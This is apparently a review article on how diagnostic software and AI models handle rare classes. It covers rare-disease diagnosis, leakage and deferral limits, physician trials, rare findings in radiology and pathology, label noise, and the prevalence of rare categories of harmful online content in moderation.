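Reese and colleagues did not separate diseases by prevalence. Jiang and colleagues did, and their results show where the software helps most.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap method | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Llama, the best of the small general models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both beat the overlap method on less rare diseases. On ultra-rare diseases, the overlap method did much better than Llama, but its lead of about three points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not statistically significant.

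The overlap method's accuracy is also uncertain because of leakage. For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the publication that described the patient had contributed to the disease's profile, so the method was partly matching patients with their own published descriptions. It scored 49.4% with no correction, 25.6% when Jiang and colleagues removed the findings that only the patient's own publication supported, and 5.2% when they removed every finding that publication supported, even those that other publications confirmed.

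The true figure probably lies between the two. The milder control misses some leakage because a single curator created 98.7% of the patient records and also wrote many of the disease profiles. The stricter control discards well-established medical knowledge. The researchers also ran the unchanged method on 243 ultra-rare cases that other groups had curated, and it scored 23.0%. This suggests the higher figure is closer to the truth on average, but the score ranged from 0% to 53.8% across the three sources of these cases. The language models had no leakage control and may have been trained on the same case reports.

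### Why Exomiser's scores differ

Exomiser's published scores vary widely. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more scores, one from Reese and colleagues' cases and one from hospital records. The last row of the table is an earlier result that Reese and colleagues cite.

| Test | Input | What had to come first | Score |
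|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues, 5,213 published cases | Curated findings | The disease or its close group | 35.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, same cases | Curated findings | The exact disease | 27.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 939 ultra-rare cases | Curated findings | The causative gene | 13.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, 4,306 hospital records | Findings extracted by software | The exact disease | 5.7% |
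| 100,000 Genomes Project, 4,877 solved cases | Findings and genome | The causative gene | 82.6% |

Jiang and colleagues' figure is lower than Reese and colleagues' mainly because the task was harder. Exomiser had to pick one gene out of about 20,000, and the figure covers only ultra-rare diseases. The lack of genetic data, which Jiang and colleagues also mention, cannot explain the difference, since Reese and colleagues did not use genetic data either.

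The 5.7% on hospital records was based on findings that software had extracted from doctors' notes, many of them irrelevant to the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues then kept only the findings that matched the profile of the confirmed disease. Among patients with more than four such findings, the share with the right disease in Exomiser's top five rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. This filtering is impossible before the diagnosis is known, but the experiment shows how much the irrelevant findings reduced accuracy.

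Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned language model, RareSeek-R1, scored 68.4% on the same records when it read the full notes. It had trained on records from the same hospitals, but it also scored 71.9% on 283 patients from other hospitals, where Exomiser scored 4.6%. Its score on the first set of records fell from 68.4% to 19.2% when it received only the extracted findings. Symptom-matching software is therefore a strong baseline when an expert has chosen and coded the findings, but a weak one when the findings are extracted automatically.

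### Giving a language model tools and databases

A language model can also consult curated databases while it works on a case. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) describes DeepRare, which uses several cooperating language-model agents and more than 40 tools and knowledge sources. When given HPO terms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.18% of cases on average. On 168 cases with genetic data, it diagnosed about 116 correctly (69.1%), compared with about 94 (55.9%) for Exomiser.

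DeepRare did less well when Chen and colleagues ran it on their own hospital patients. It put the correct disease in its top five for 32%, 37% and 63% of patients at three hospitals. RaDaR scored far higher when it used the full notes, but about the same when it used only coded findings. The information lost in coding therefore seems to matter more here than the choice of system. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepRare, because one of its tools was unavailable and only part of its case library was public.

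In their meta-analysis, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues pooled eight results for systems with retrieval, agents or fine-tuning and eleven for plain language models. The augmented systems averaged 52.5% and the plain models 35.4%. Since the two groups were given different tests, the four papers that compared both kinds on the same cases are better evidence. The augmented system scored higher in all four, by 4.5 to 36 points.

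Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieval by running RareSeek-R1 with and without a database that links variants, genes, findings and diseases.

| Cases | Input | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,213 published cases | Coded findings | 21.0% | 41.4% |
| 147 hospital patients | Full notes | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| 147 hospital patients | Full notes and likely causative variants | 57.5% | 77.0% |

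Retrieval nearly doubled accuracy on the published cases but made almost no difference with hospital notes alone. Leakage may explain part of this contrast, because the database draws on the same kind of curated profiles as the overlap method, and those profiles come partly from published patients. The large gain with genetic variants is more convincing, because a variant gives the model something specific to look up.

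### Combining several models' answers

Different language models often make different mistakes on the same patient, and *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences. A panel of models diagnosed each case independently, and together their answers included an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient. A machine-learning step trained on labelled cases then weighed the answers and produced one ranking.

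On 8,567 cases, RareLens ranked the correct disease first 65.5% of the time using information from the first visit, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model. With later test results, the figures rose to 88.4% and 81.0%. The trained step also beat simple averaging and voting, so using several models was not the only reason for the improvement.

RareLens corrected at least 26% of the first-visit errors of every individual model. For GPT-5, those corrections amount to about 11% of all cases. RareLens's overall lead over GPT-5 was only 8.4 points, so it must also have been wrong in nearly 3% of all cases where GPT-5 was right. The main results break accuracy down by medical specialty, not by prevalence, so they don't show whether the gain extends to ultra-rare diseases.

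Jiang and colleagues had less success with a similar idea on ultra-rare cases. Choosing correctly between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the overlap method every time would have given the right answer in 39.2% of cases, far more than either method alone. But the classifier they trained to make that choice was right in only 25.7%, against 25.4% for the overlap method on those cases. The two methods solved different cases, but the available confidence scores did not reliably show which one was right.

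### Diseases missing from the training data

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy on the diseases in the training set without improving it on others. The clearest example in the meta-analysis is MINT, whose accuracy was 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on others. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MINT as a small text-only model that learned from the predictions of another model, which also used photographs of patients' faces. For each training case, the other model supplied the most and least likely diseases, and MINT learned to prefer the most likely ones. This procedure gives MINT no information about diseases outside the training set.

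Nguyen, Yang and colleagues give RareSeek-R1 as a second example because it scored 68.4% on its own hospitals' records and 39.2% on RareBench. But it scored 71.9% at other hospitals, which suggests a different explanation for the low RareBench score. RareBench contains coded findings instead of full notes, and RareSeek-R1 does much worse with coded findings even on patients from its own hospitals.

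Artificial cases can extend a training set to diseases with no real cases. Chen and colleagues sampled findings from curated disease profiles and had GPT-4o turn them into realistic case histories. They compared two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one trained only on real cases and one trained on real and artificial cases. For diseases with no real training cases, the artificial ones raised accuracy by 7.3 points, the largest gain for any group. This is stronger evidence that added examples help than the food recall contest provides, because the two versions used the same base model and differed in their training data. The method needs a disease profile, so nearly 2,000 rare diseases without one remained outside RaDaR's training data.

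### A limit on what deferral can achieve

A system that is often wrong could still be useful if it answered only when it was likely to be right and deferred other cases to a doctor. Jiang and colleagues use a counting argument to show when this cannot work.

Suppose a system's first answer is right for a share p of N patients, and it endorses that answer for a share c of them. It has pN correct answers in total, so the cN answers it endorses cannot include more than pN correct ones. Dividing by cN gives

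$$\text{accuracy on answered cases} \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Llama-3.1-8B was right on 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, or 46 in every 1,000. If it answered only 100 of 1,000 cases (c = 10%), its accuracy could not exceed 46%, even if those 100 included every case it would get right. To be right at least half the time, it could answer at most 92 cases. Better calibration would not raise these limits, because it does not change how many answers are correct.

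Llama fell far short of even this limit. It gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, so the most confident group its scores could separate contained 92% of the cases. Only 5% of the answers in that group were right.

The limit on accuracy is higher when the model can suggest more diseases. Llama's top five included the correct disease in 8.4% of cases, so the limit at 10% coverage rises to 84% if a doctor is willing to consider five diseases. The limit is also higher for a more accurate model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 22.4% accuracy, could in principle be right every time if it answered only 10% of cases. Actual accuracy can still be far below the limit. When Llama answered only 2% to 3% of cases, the limit was 100%, but its accuracy was about 11%.

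### The gap between the top two scores

Taking the cases with the highest top score is a poor way to choose which ones symptom-matching software should answer. A patient with twenty recorded findings shares more of them with almost every disease than a patient with three does, so all of that patient's scores are higher. If one patient's two best diseases score 60 and 59, and another's score 20 and 12, the first patient has the higher top score, but the second has a much clearer best match.

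Subtracting the second score from the first removes this effect. If every score for a patient is the sum of a shared part b and a part r specific to the disease, then

$$s_1 - s_2 = (b + r_1) - (b + r_2) = r_1 - r_2$$

Jiang and colleagues compared the two signals on ultra-rare cases, each time answering the most confident 10%.

| Software | Accuracy on all cases | Chosen by top score | Chosen by gap |
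|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, findings only | 13.3% | 0% to 4.3% | 29.0% |
| Overlap method | About 25% | 45.8% | 81.0% |

Exomiser's top-score result is a range because 228 cases tied at the cutoff. The overlap method's 81.0% holds only under the milder leakage control and falls to 12.3% under the stricter one. The 81.0% also depends on complete records, since accuracy on the answered cases fell to about 40% when the researchers removed the most informative half of each patient's findings. They calculate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy at this coverage would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, far more than anyone has collected.

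The gap is a poor signal of whether the correct disease is in the database at all. If it is missing, every disease in the database may match badly, but the gap can still be large because one matches much less badly than the rest. In tests on text search, the gap was worse than the top score at detecting that the right answer was missing.

Using the gap also leaves out patients with short records. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings qualified for an endorsed answer, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Yet the overlap method was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven. The gap would therefore seldom help people at their first appointment, people who see a general practitioner instead of a specialist, or patients in health systems that do not code findings in detail. Correcting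 for record length reduced accuracy on the answered cases from 81.0% to 70.7%.

Deferral has its own risks. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its answer than when they had no system, because they took the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose showing the doctor the full list of suggestions in every case and adding a confidence mark only to some.

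### What happened when doctors used a model

Retrospective tests can show that a model would have suggested the right disease, but not that a doctor would have acted on the suggestion. RaDaR, for example, was tested on the records of 113 patients, and in 61% of cases it listed the final diagnosis before the doctors had documented any suspicion of it. It could list up to ten diseases at each visit, and a doctor might have ignored the right one or ordered unnecessary tests for the others.

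Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR's effect on doctors directly in a randomised trial, reported in June 2026. They recruited 84 neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. Each physician diagnosed five real rare-disease cases, first unaided and then with help. The control group could search the internet but not use a language model, while the other group had both the internet and RaDaR.

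| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct, with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Time per case, with help | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7) without taking more time. Physicians with RaDaR improved by 36 points over their unaided answers, but the control group, which had only the internet, improved by 16.5, so a study without a control group would have greatly overstated the benefit. In Yang and colleagues' study of RareSeek-R1, nine physicians improved by 9 to 17 points, depending on their experience, when they reviewed the same 110 cases with its help two weeks later, but no control group reviewed them again without it.

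The trial also found that physicians with RaDaR made fewer errors than the control group but were much more confident in the errors they made. Tests of the model alone would have missed this danger. The percentages imply that physicians gave confident wrong answers in about 20% of all cases in the control group and about 33% with RaDaR. Such errors may be the most harmful kind, since a physician who feels sure has little reason to order another test or refer the patient to a specialist.

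The trial was easier than ordinary clinical practice because every case was a rare disease and the physicians had signed up for a study of rare diseases. It compared RaDaR with internet search, not with a general language model or Exomiser, so it does not show which kind of software helps doctors most. It also did not measure whether patients received better treatment.

The RareLens team tested 23 physicians on a mixture of 371 rare and 916 other cases, which is closer to ordinary practice. Unaided, the physicians recognised that a rare disease was likely in 36.9% of the rare cases. Seeing RareLens's output raised this to 56.9%, but RareLens alone reached 78.4%. The physicians had committed to an assessment before seeing the output, which the researchers suggest made them less willing to change their minds.

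Screening every patient this way would also produce many false alarms. In the main test set, where 27% of patients had a rare disease, the screening part of RareLens had a recall of 77.8%, a false-alarm rate of 6.5% and a precision of 81.8%. If only 5% of patients had a rare disease, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 39%.

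## Rare findings in X-rays, scans and tissue slides

Some rare diseases look so distinctive on a scan that they may be easier to recognise than common ones. General-purpose models sometimes score higher on rare diseases when they diagnose from images, but the result depends heavily on where the cases come from.

### Teaching files and hospital cases

In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on 720 radiology cases. Half of the cases in this test, RadM-Bench, are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public online collection, and 45.6% of these involve rare diseases. The other half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital, and 8.6% of these involve rare diseases. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

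Each model ranked five possible diagnoses. Two radiologists gave each diagnosis 1 point for the right type of disease, 2 if it also included the location or the cause, and 3 if it included both. They multiplied the points by a weight that falls from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and the highest result was the model's score for the case. A complete diagnosis in second place scores 3 × 0.8, or 2.4.

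Given only the patient's history, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set, but seven did better on common diseases in the hospital set. When the models also received images, all ten did better on rare diseases in the teaching set, and five did in the hospital set. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

| Cases and input | o3, rare | o3, common | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rare | Gemini 2.5 Flash, common |
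|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, history only | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Teaching, with images | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| Hospital, history only | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Hospital, with images | 1.15 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

### Why rare diseases sometimes scored higher

The models may have seen the teaching cases during pretraining, because Eurorad has been online for many years. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. If prior exposure were the main explanation, scores on rare diseases should be lower in the hospital set, whose cases were not public. When the models had only the patient's history, Gemini's score fell from 0.62 to 0.32, but o3's stayed at about 0.6. o3 lost most of its advantage on rare diseases because it did better on common ones. Prior exposure also can't explain why both models did better on rare diseases than on common ones when they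 were given images from the unpublished cases.

Distinctive images are a more likely explanation for that result. Teaching collections tend to contain classic examples, and some rare diseases may look distinctive in hospital patients too. But a distinctive sign helps only a model that has learned which disease causes it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smallest models, scored 0.19 on rare hospital cases with images and 0.53 on common ones.

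A radiologist had also chosen the most informative images, which helped the models find the signs. When the researchers replaced these images with full scans at ten frames per second, all eight models that could process them scored 5% to 31% lower.

The hospital set has only 31 rare cases, so chance could explain many of its differences. The published confidence intervals imply that o3's gap between rare and common hospital cases must be at least about 0.35 to stand out from chance. Its gap is 0.03 with history alone, which is far below that threshold, and 0.39 with images, which is barely above it. The results for the "seven of ten models" are also not independent, because every model diagnosed the same 31 cases.

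The two sets also define rarity differently. Wu and colleagues used a US catalogue of rare diseases for the teaching cases and China's official list for the hospital cases, so the same disease could count as rare in one set and common in the other. The scoring may also matter, because the name of a rare disease often specifies its cause or location and so may earn more points than the name of a common disease.

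Language is a less likely cause. When the researchers translated the hospital histories into English, all ten models scored lower, although the translation may have lost some information. A clearer test of rarity would need a few hundred rare hospital cases, classified by the same list as the teaching cases.

### Common and rare findings on chest X-rays

The CXR-LT challenges are contests in detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays, and they report scores by how common each finding is. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 377,110 images from one US hospital and 40 findings with training labels. The latest edition, described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has 142,928 training images from a Spanish collection and 30 labelled findings.

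Both contests use average precision. For each finding, the system ranks all test images from most to least likely to show it. If P images really show the finding, and the i-th of them is in position rᵢ, then

$$\text{Average precision} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

If two images show a fracture and the system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. The final score is the unweighted mean of average precision over all findings. The table gives a separate mean for the findings in each frequency band.

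| System | Over 10% of images | 1–10% | 0.1–1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 winner | 0.567 | 0.263 | 0.136 (all under 1%) | – |
| 2026 winner | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2026 second place | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |

Much of the drop in scores from common to rare findings could come from how average precision is calculated. Like ordinary precision, it depends on prevalence, so a detector that recognises a common and a rare finding equally well still scores lower on the rare one.

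Recall avoids this problem, but it depends on the probability cutoff for reporting a finding. The 2024 winner missed 6% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), a common finding, and every pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), a rare one. A system seldom gives a rare finding a probability above a fixed cutoff such as 0.5. Lowering the cutoff for each rare finding would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. Pulmonary embolism is also hard to see on an ordinary X-ray, so doctors usually look for it with a CT scan.

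The 2026 winner's score of 0.826 on the rarest findings is weak evidence that it detects them well. At a frequency below 0.1%, the 1,400 test images would include only one or two examples of each. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around a lung), the winner scored 1.000, the fourth-place team 0.167 and the second-place team 0.013. These scores would result if only one image showed the finding and the teams ranked it first, sixth and about 77th, respectively.

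Such results can account for much of a winner's lead. The winner's mean score was 0.585, compared with 0.483 for the second-place team. About 60% of that lead came from hydropneumothorax and emphysema (damaged air sacs in the lungs), on which the winner also scored 1.000.

### What the winning teams did

The 2026 winners, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, describe their system in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026). They started with a network pretrained on chest X-rays from another hospital, gave rare findings more weight in training, showed the network images of them more often, and averaged the predictions of two models. They don't report results with each part removed, so the contribution of each is unknown.

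Comparing teams also does not show whether methods for handling imbalanced data improve results on rare findings. Most of the leading teams in 2026, including the team in sixth place, used a loss function designed for imbalanced data, but Dong and colleagues list none for the team in second. In 2024, the winner generated 100 artificial images for each rare disease, while the next three teams weighted their losses. On findings below 1%, the four teams scored 0.136, 0.133, 0.136 and 0.125, in order of rank. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that both approaches can help, but the differences are small and there is no comparison with a system that used neither.

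A system that ranks images well can still do badly at the fixed cutoff. The 2026 winner's average recall was 30%, compared with 51% for the third-place team, whose ranking score was much lower. A hospital that wanted alarms instead of a ranked list would have to set a new cutoff for each finding before choosing between the two systems.

### Findings without training labels

Both contests also included findings for which the teams had no training labels. The best score on the five such findings in 2024 was 0.129, and the best on the six in 2026 was 0.432. The 2026 winners used an image–text model that works like CLIP but was trained on chest X-rays and their reports.

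The higher score in 2026 is not good evidence of progress, because the tests were very different. Every image in the 2026 test showed at least one of the six findings, whereas the 2024 test used the general set of 78,946 images. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists entries that ranked images no better than chance and still scored 0.169. A random ranking should score roughly the average share of images that show each finding, and 0.169 matches that share.

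| Finding | Share of test images | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 71.1% | 0.878 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 9.4% | 0.640 |
| Goiter (enlarged thyroid) | 9.4% | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 6.5% | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 3.6% | 0.127 |
| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 0.8% | 0.023 |

A random ranking would score about 0.71 on scoliosis but about 0.09 on bulla, so the winner's 0.640 on bulla is arguably the more impressive result. The low score for infarction is based on just three images.

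These findings lacked labels, but the model had probably encountered them in pretraining. It learned from reports at the US hospital that supplied data for the 2024 contest, and the contest organisers had used those reports to label scoliosis, bulla and osteopenia. The task therefore tests whether a model can use what it learned from reports without labelled examples, not whether it can recognise a completely unfamiliar finding.

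### How wrong labels make rare classes look worse

Checking hundreds of thousands of X-rays by hand would be too expensive, so researchers often use software to extract labels from the radiologists' reports. If they treat those labels as correct when testing a model, the labelling errors count against the model. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect at different levels of prevalence.

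Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a model identifies every patient correctly. The labelling software finds all 1,000 but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. The test now has 1,900 supposedly ill patients, and the perfect model flags only 1,000 of them. Its recall appears to be 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this result for a labeller with 95% specificity, but the correct figure for that labeller is 69%.)

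A perfect model's apparent recall equals the labeller's precision, so the usual formula for precision gives that recall at any prevalence. The table shows the results for labellers that find every true case. Specificity is the share of healthy patients the labeller labels correctly, or 1 minus its false-alarm rate.

| Prevalence | Apparent recall, 90% specificity | Apparent recall, 99% specificity |
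|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The model is perfect in every row, yet it seems to fail on rare diseases. At a prevalence of 1%, the labeller would need a specificity of about 99.95% for the model's apparent recall to reach 95%. Wrong labels alone can therefore create a large gap in apparent recall between common and rare classes.

The 2024 contest shows that the problem is realistic. Lin and colleagues compared its labelling software with 406 reports that people had labelled by hand. The software's precision averaged 71% over 26 findings, but was 56% for pneumothorax (air around a lung) and 19% for pneumonia. If scored against the software's labels for those reports, a perfect pneumonia detector would appear to have a recall of 19%. GPT-4o's precision averaged 79% across findings but was only 44% for pneumonia.

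Label errors can also make a model look better than it is. An imperfect model's apparent recall depends on whether its mistakes coincide with the labeller's. Chavoshi and colleagues found that, for a model with 95% recall and specificity at 10% prevalence, apparent recall can differ by as much as 37 points between the best and worst cases. A model trained on the software's labels may learn the same mistakes and score well for repeating them. The 2026 contest reduced both problems by using radiologist-reviewed labels for its main test, though its training labels still came from reports.

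### Rare cancers in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A scanned slide is too large for a model to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles. A large pretrained model turns each tile into a vector, and a smaller classifier combines the vectors into a prediction for the whole slide. Pretraining needs no diagnostic labels, which makes it attractive for cancers with few labelled cases.

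Virchow has 632 million parameters and was trained on about 1.5 million slides. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, compared it with three earlier models trained on less data. They trained a cancer detector on each model's vectors in the same way and tested each detector on nine common and seven rare types of cancer. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer sample scores higher than a randomly chosen sample without cancer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

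| Pretrained model | All cancers | Cervical cancer | Bone cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| UNI | 0.940 | 0.830 | 0.813 |
| Phikon | 0.932 | 0.810 | 0.822 |
| CTransPath | 0.907 | 0.753 | 0.728 |

Virchow's AUC across the seven rare cancers was 0.937, only slightly below its overall figure. Its lead over CTransPath was 0.043 overall but 0.122 for cervical cancer and 0.113 for bone cancer. These larger leads are good evidence that better pretraining can help on rare cancers, though these were the two hardest rare types and so had the most room for improvement. The models also differ in training method, so size and data may not explain the whole difference. The training data for both Virchow and the detectors contained no cervical tissue, which could explain the low scores on cervical cancer better than its rarity in patients does.

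Vorontsov and colleagues also compared the Virchow detector with commercial products that were each designed for one type of tissue. The prostate product was trained on 66,713 labelled tissue blocks, whereas the Virchow detector's training data included only 2,829 prostate samples. On ordinary prostate cases, the product had a higher AUC (0.995 against 0.980). The Virchow detector did better on several rare variants, including some unusual breast cancers and two of four types of lymphoma, but few samples of these variants were available. Several of the researchers work for Paige, which makes the commercial products and helped develop Virchow.

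Later models use even more data. Virchow2 was trained on more than 3.1 million slides, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. Researchers have also moved to harder tasks, such as identifying the exact subtype of a rare cancer instead of only detecting cancer.

### Naming rare subtypes from a few slides

*Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four image–text models on 56 subtypes of rare cancer. On 30 subtypes of brain tumour, the models' zero-shot accuracy ranged from about 10% to 40%, with each subtype weighted equally. The best model, KEEP, reached 68% with ten training slides per subtype, a gain of 27 points.

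PathPT, the method that achieved this, leaves the pretrained model unchanged and learns better prompts from the labelled slides. It first uses the model's zero-shot predictions to find tiles that match the slide's diagnosis, then trains on those tiles. With the three weaker models, whose tile predictions were less reliable, PathPT did worse on brain tumours than standard classifiers that used only the image vectors.

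KEEP also did better on common cancers. On five subtypes of ovarian cancer, its accuracy rose from 66% zero-shot to 82% with PathPT and ten slides per subtype. The lower scores on brain tumours may not be due to rarity, because random guessing is right only 3% of the time among 30 subtypes, compared with 20% among five.

On rare childhood cancers, the best accuracy rose from 44% with one training slide per subtype to 54% with five, but only to 55% with ten. Several subtypes had no more than five different training slides, so the researchers had to repeat slides to reach ten. He et al. attribute the small final gain mainly to this repetition.

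### Searching an archive for similar tumours

A hospital can also use a pretrained model to find old cases that resemble a new one. The pathologist then compares the slides directly instead of receiving only a label. Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues tested this on 137 cases of 12 tumour types in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026). They removed each case from the archive in turn and searched the rest for similar ones, without training a new classifier.

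When a pathologist chose the area of the slide to search with, the first case Atlas2 retrieved was of the correct type 62.5% of the time, with each type weighted equally. Atlas2 has about 2 billion parameters and learned from 5.5 million slides. UNI2h, which has 681 million parameters, scored 50.2%, and two smaller versions of Atlas2 scored 52.3% and 54.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. With automatically chosen areas, Atlas2 had a significant lead of about 6 points over UNI2h and its own smallest version, but no significant lead when a correct case anywhere in the top three or five results counted as a success.

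The comparison within the Atlas2 family also understates what pretraining contributes, because the smaller versions learned from the large one and so benefited indirectly from its training on millions of slides.

Three tumour types had only two cases each, so each search had a single correct match in the archive. Every model ranked that match first for melanoma and carcinoid tumour, but none did for basal cell adenocarcinoma. Roesel and colleagues conclude that success did not depend on class size. Six searches are too few to establish that in general, but they show that one example can be enough. A likely reason for the different results is that melanoma and carcinoid tumours usually start outside the salivary glands and look unlike most salivary tumours, whereas basal cell adenocarcinoma resembles several of them.

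## Uncommon categories of harmful online content

Large online platforms have plenty of examples of rare harms but struggle to find them, whereas a hospital may see only a few patients with a rare tumour in ten years. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, so a category that makes up one piece in 10,000 still has tens of millions of examples. Hardly any of them have labels, and someone searching at random would go through thousands of other pieces to find each one.

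### From a policy to a decision

A platform's policy defines categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. To build a moderation classifier, which sorts posts into these categories, developers usually go through these steps:

1. Write detailed labelling instructions for each category.
2. Ask people to label thousands of harmful and harmless examples.
3. Train a model to give every post a score from 0 to 1 for each category.
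4. Choose a threshold for each category and flag the posts that score above it.

The scores are separate, so one post can exceed several thresholds or none. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier of this kind that OpenAI built. It gives eight scores, five for broad categories and three for severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

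OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a trained classifier infers a policy's rules from labelled examples, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes. A general language model can instead take the written policy and the post together as input. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard models, fine-tuned for this task, write out their reasoning and then a decision. ShieldGemma, a similar model from Google, estimates the probability that the post violates the policy, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the usual decision threshold of 0.5. Neither model needs labelled examples of a rare category, but either can still misapply the definition.

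### How rare the categories are

Platforms usually measure the prevalence of violating content by its share of views rather than its share of posts, because a widely seen post can do more harm than one that nobody sees. The table combines several sources. The 2026 figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and the figure for bullying comes from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Markov and colleagues sampled prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network.

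| Category | Where | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook views, second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram views, second quarter of 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook views, second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Bullying and harassment | Facebook views, early 2025 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Self-harm | Prompts to OpenAI's models, 2022 or before | 0.04% |
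| Hateful threats | Prompts to OpenAI's models, 2022 or before | 0.017% |
| All unsafe categories together | Bluesky posts, 2025 | 2.7% |

The Bluesky figure is much higher partly because it combines every category, including rudeness.

The measured prevalence of harmful content can rise without any change in what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in the measured prevalence of nudity, violence and bullying largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

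*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures this prevalence every day. A random sample would contain few violations, so Pinterest is more likely to sample posts that many people saw or that an existing classifier scored as high risk. A language model that can process both text and images then labels the sample. Pinterest weights each post's views by the inverse of its chance of selection so that oversampling risky posts does not inflate the estimate.

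Labelling errors can still inflate it. If θ is the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{measured prevalence} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. A team that knows the recall r and the false-alarm rate f can solve the equation for θ. But by the 3/n rule, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 harmless posts with no false alarms.

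### Scores for seven categories

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested Llama Guard 3 8B, an open model from Meta that checks conversations with AI systems. They compared it with much smaller models that they had trained on its labels. The table gives F1 for each category, with a threshold of 0.5 for the small models' scores.

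| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | DistilBERT (66 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
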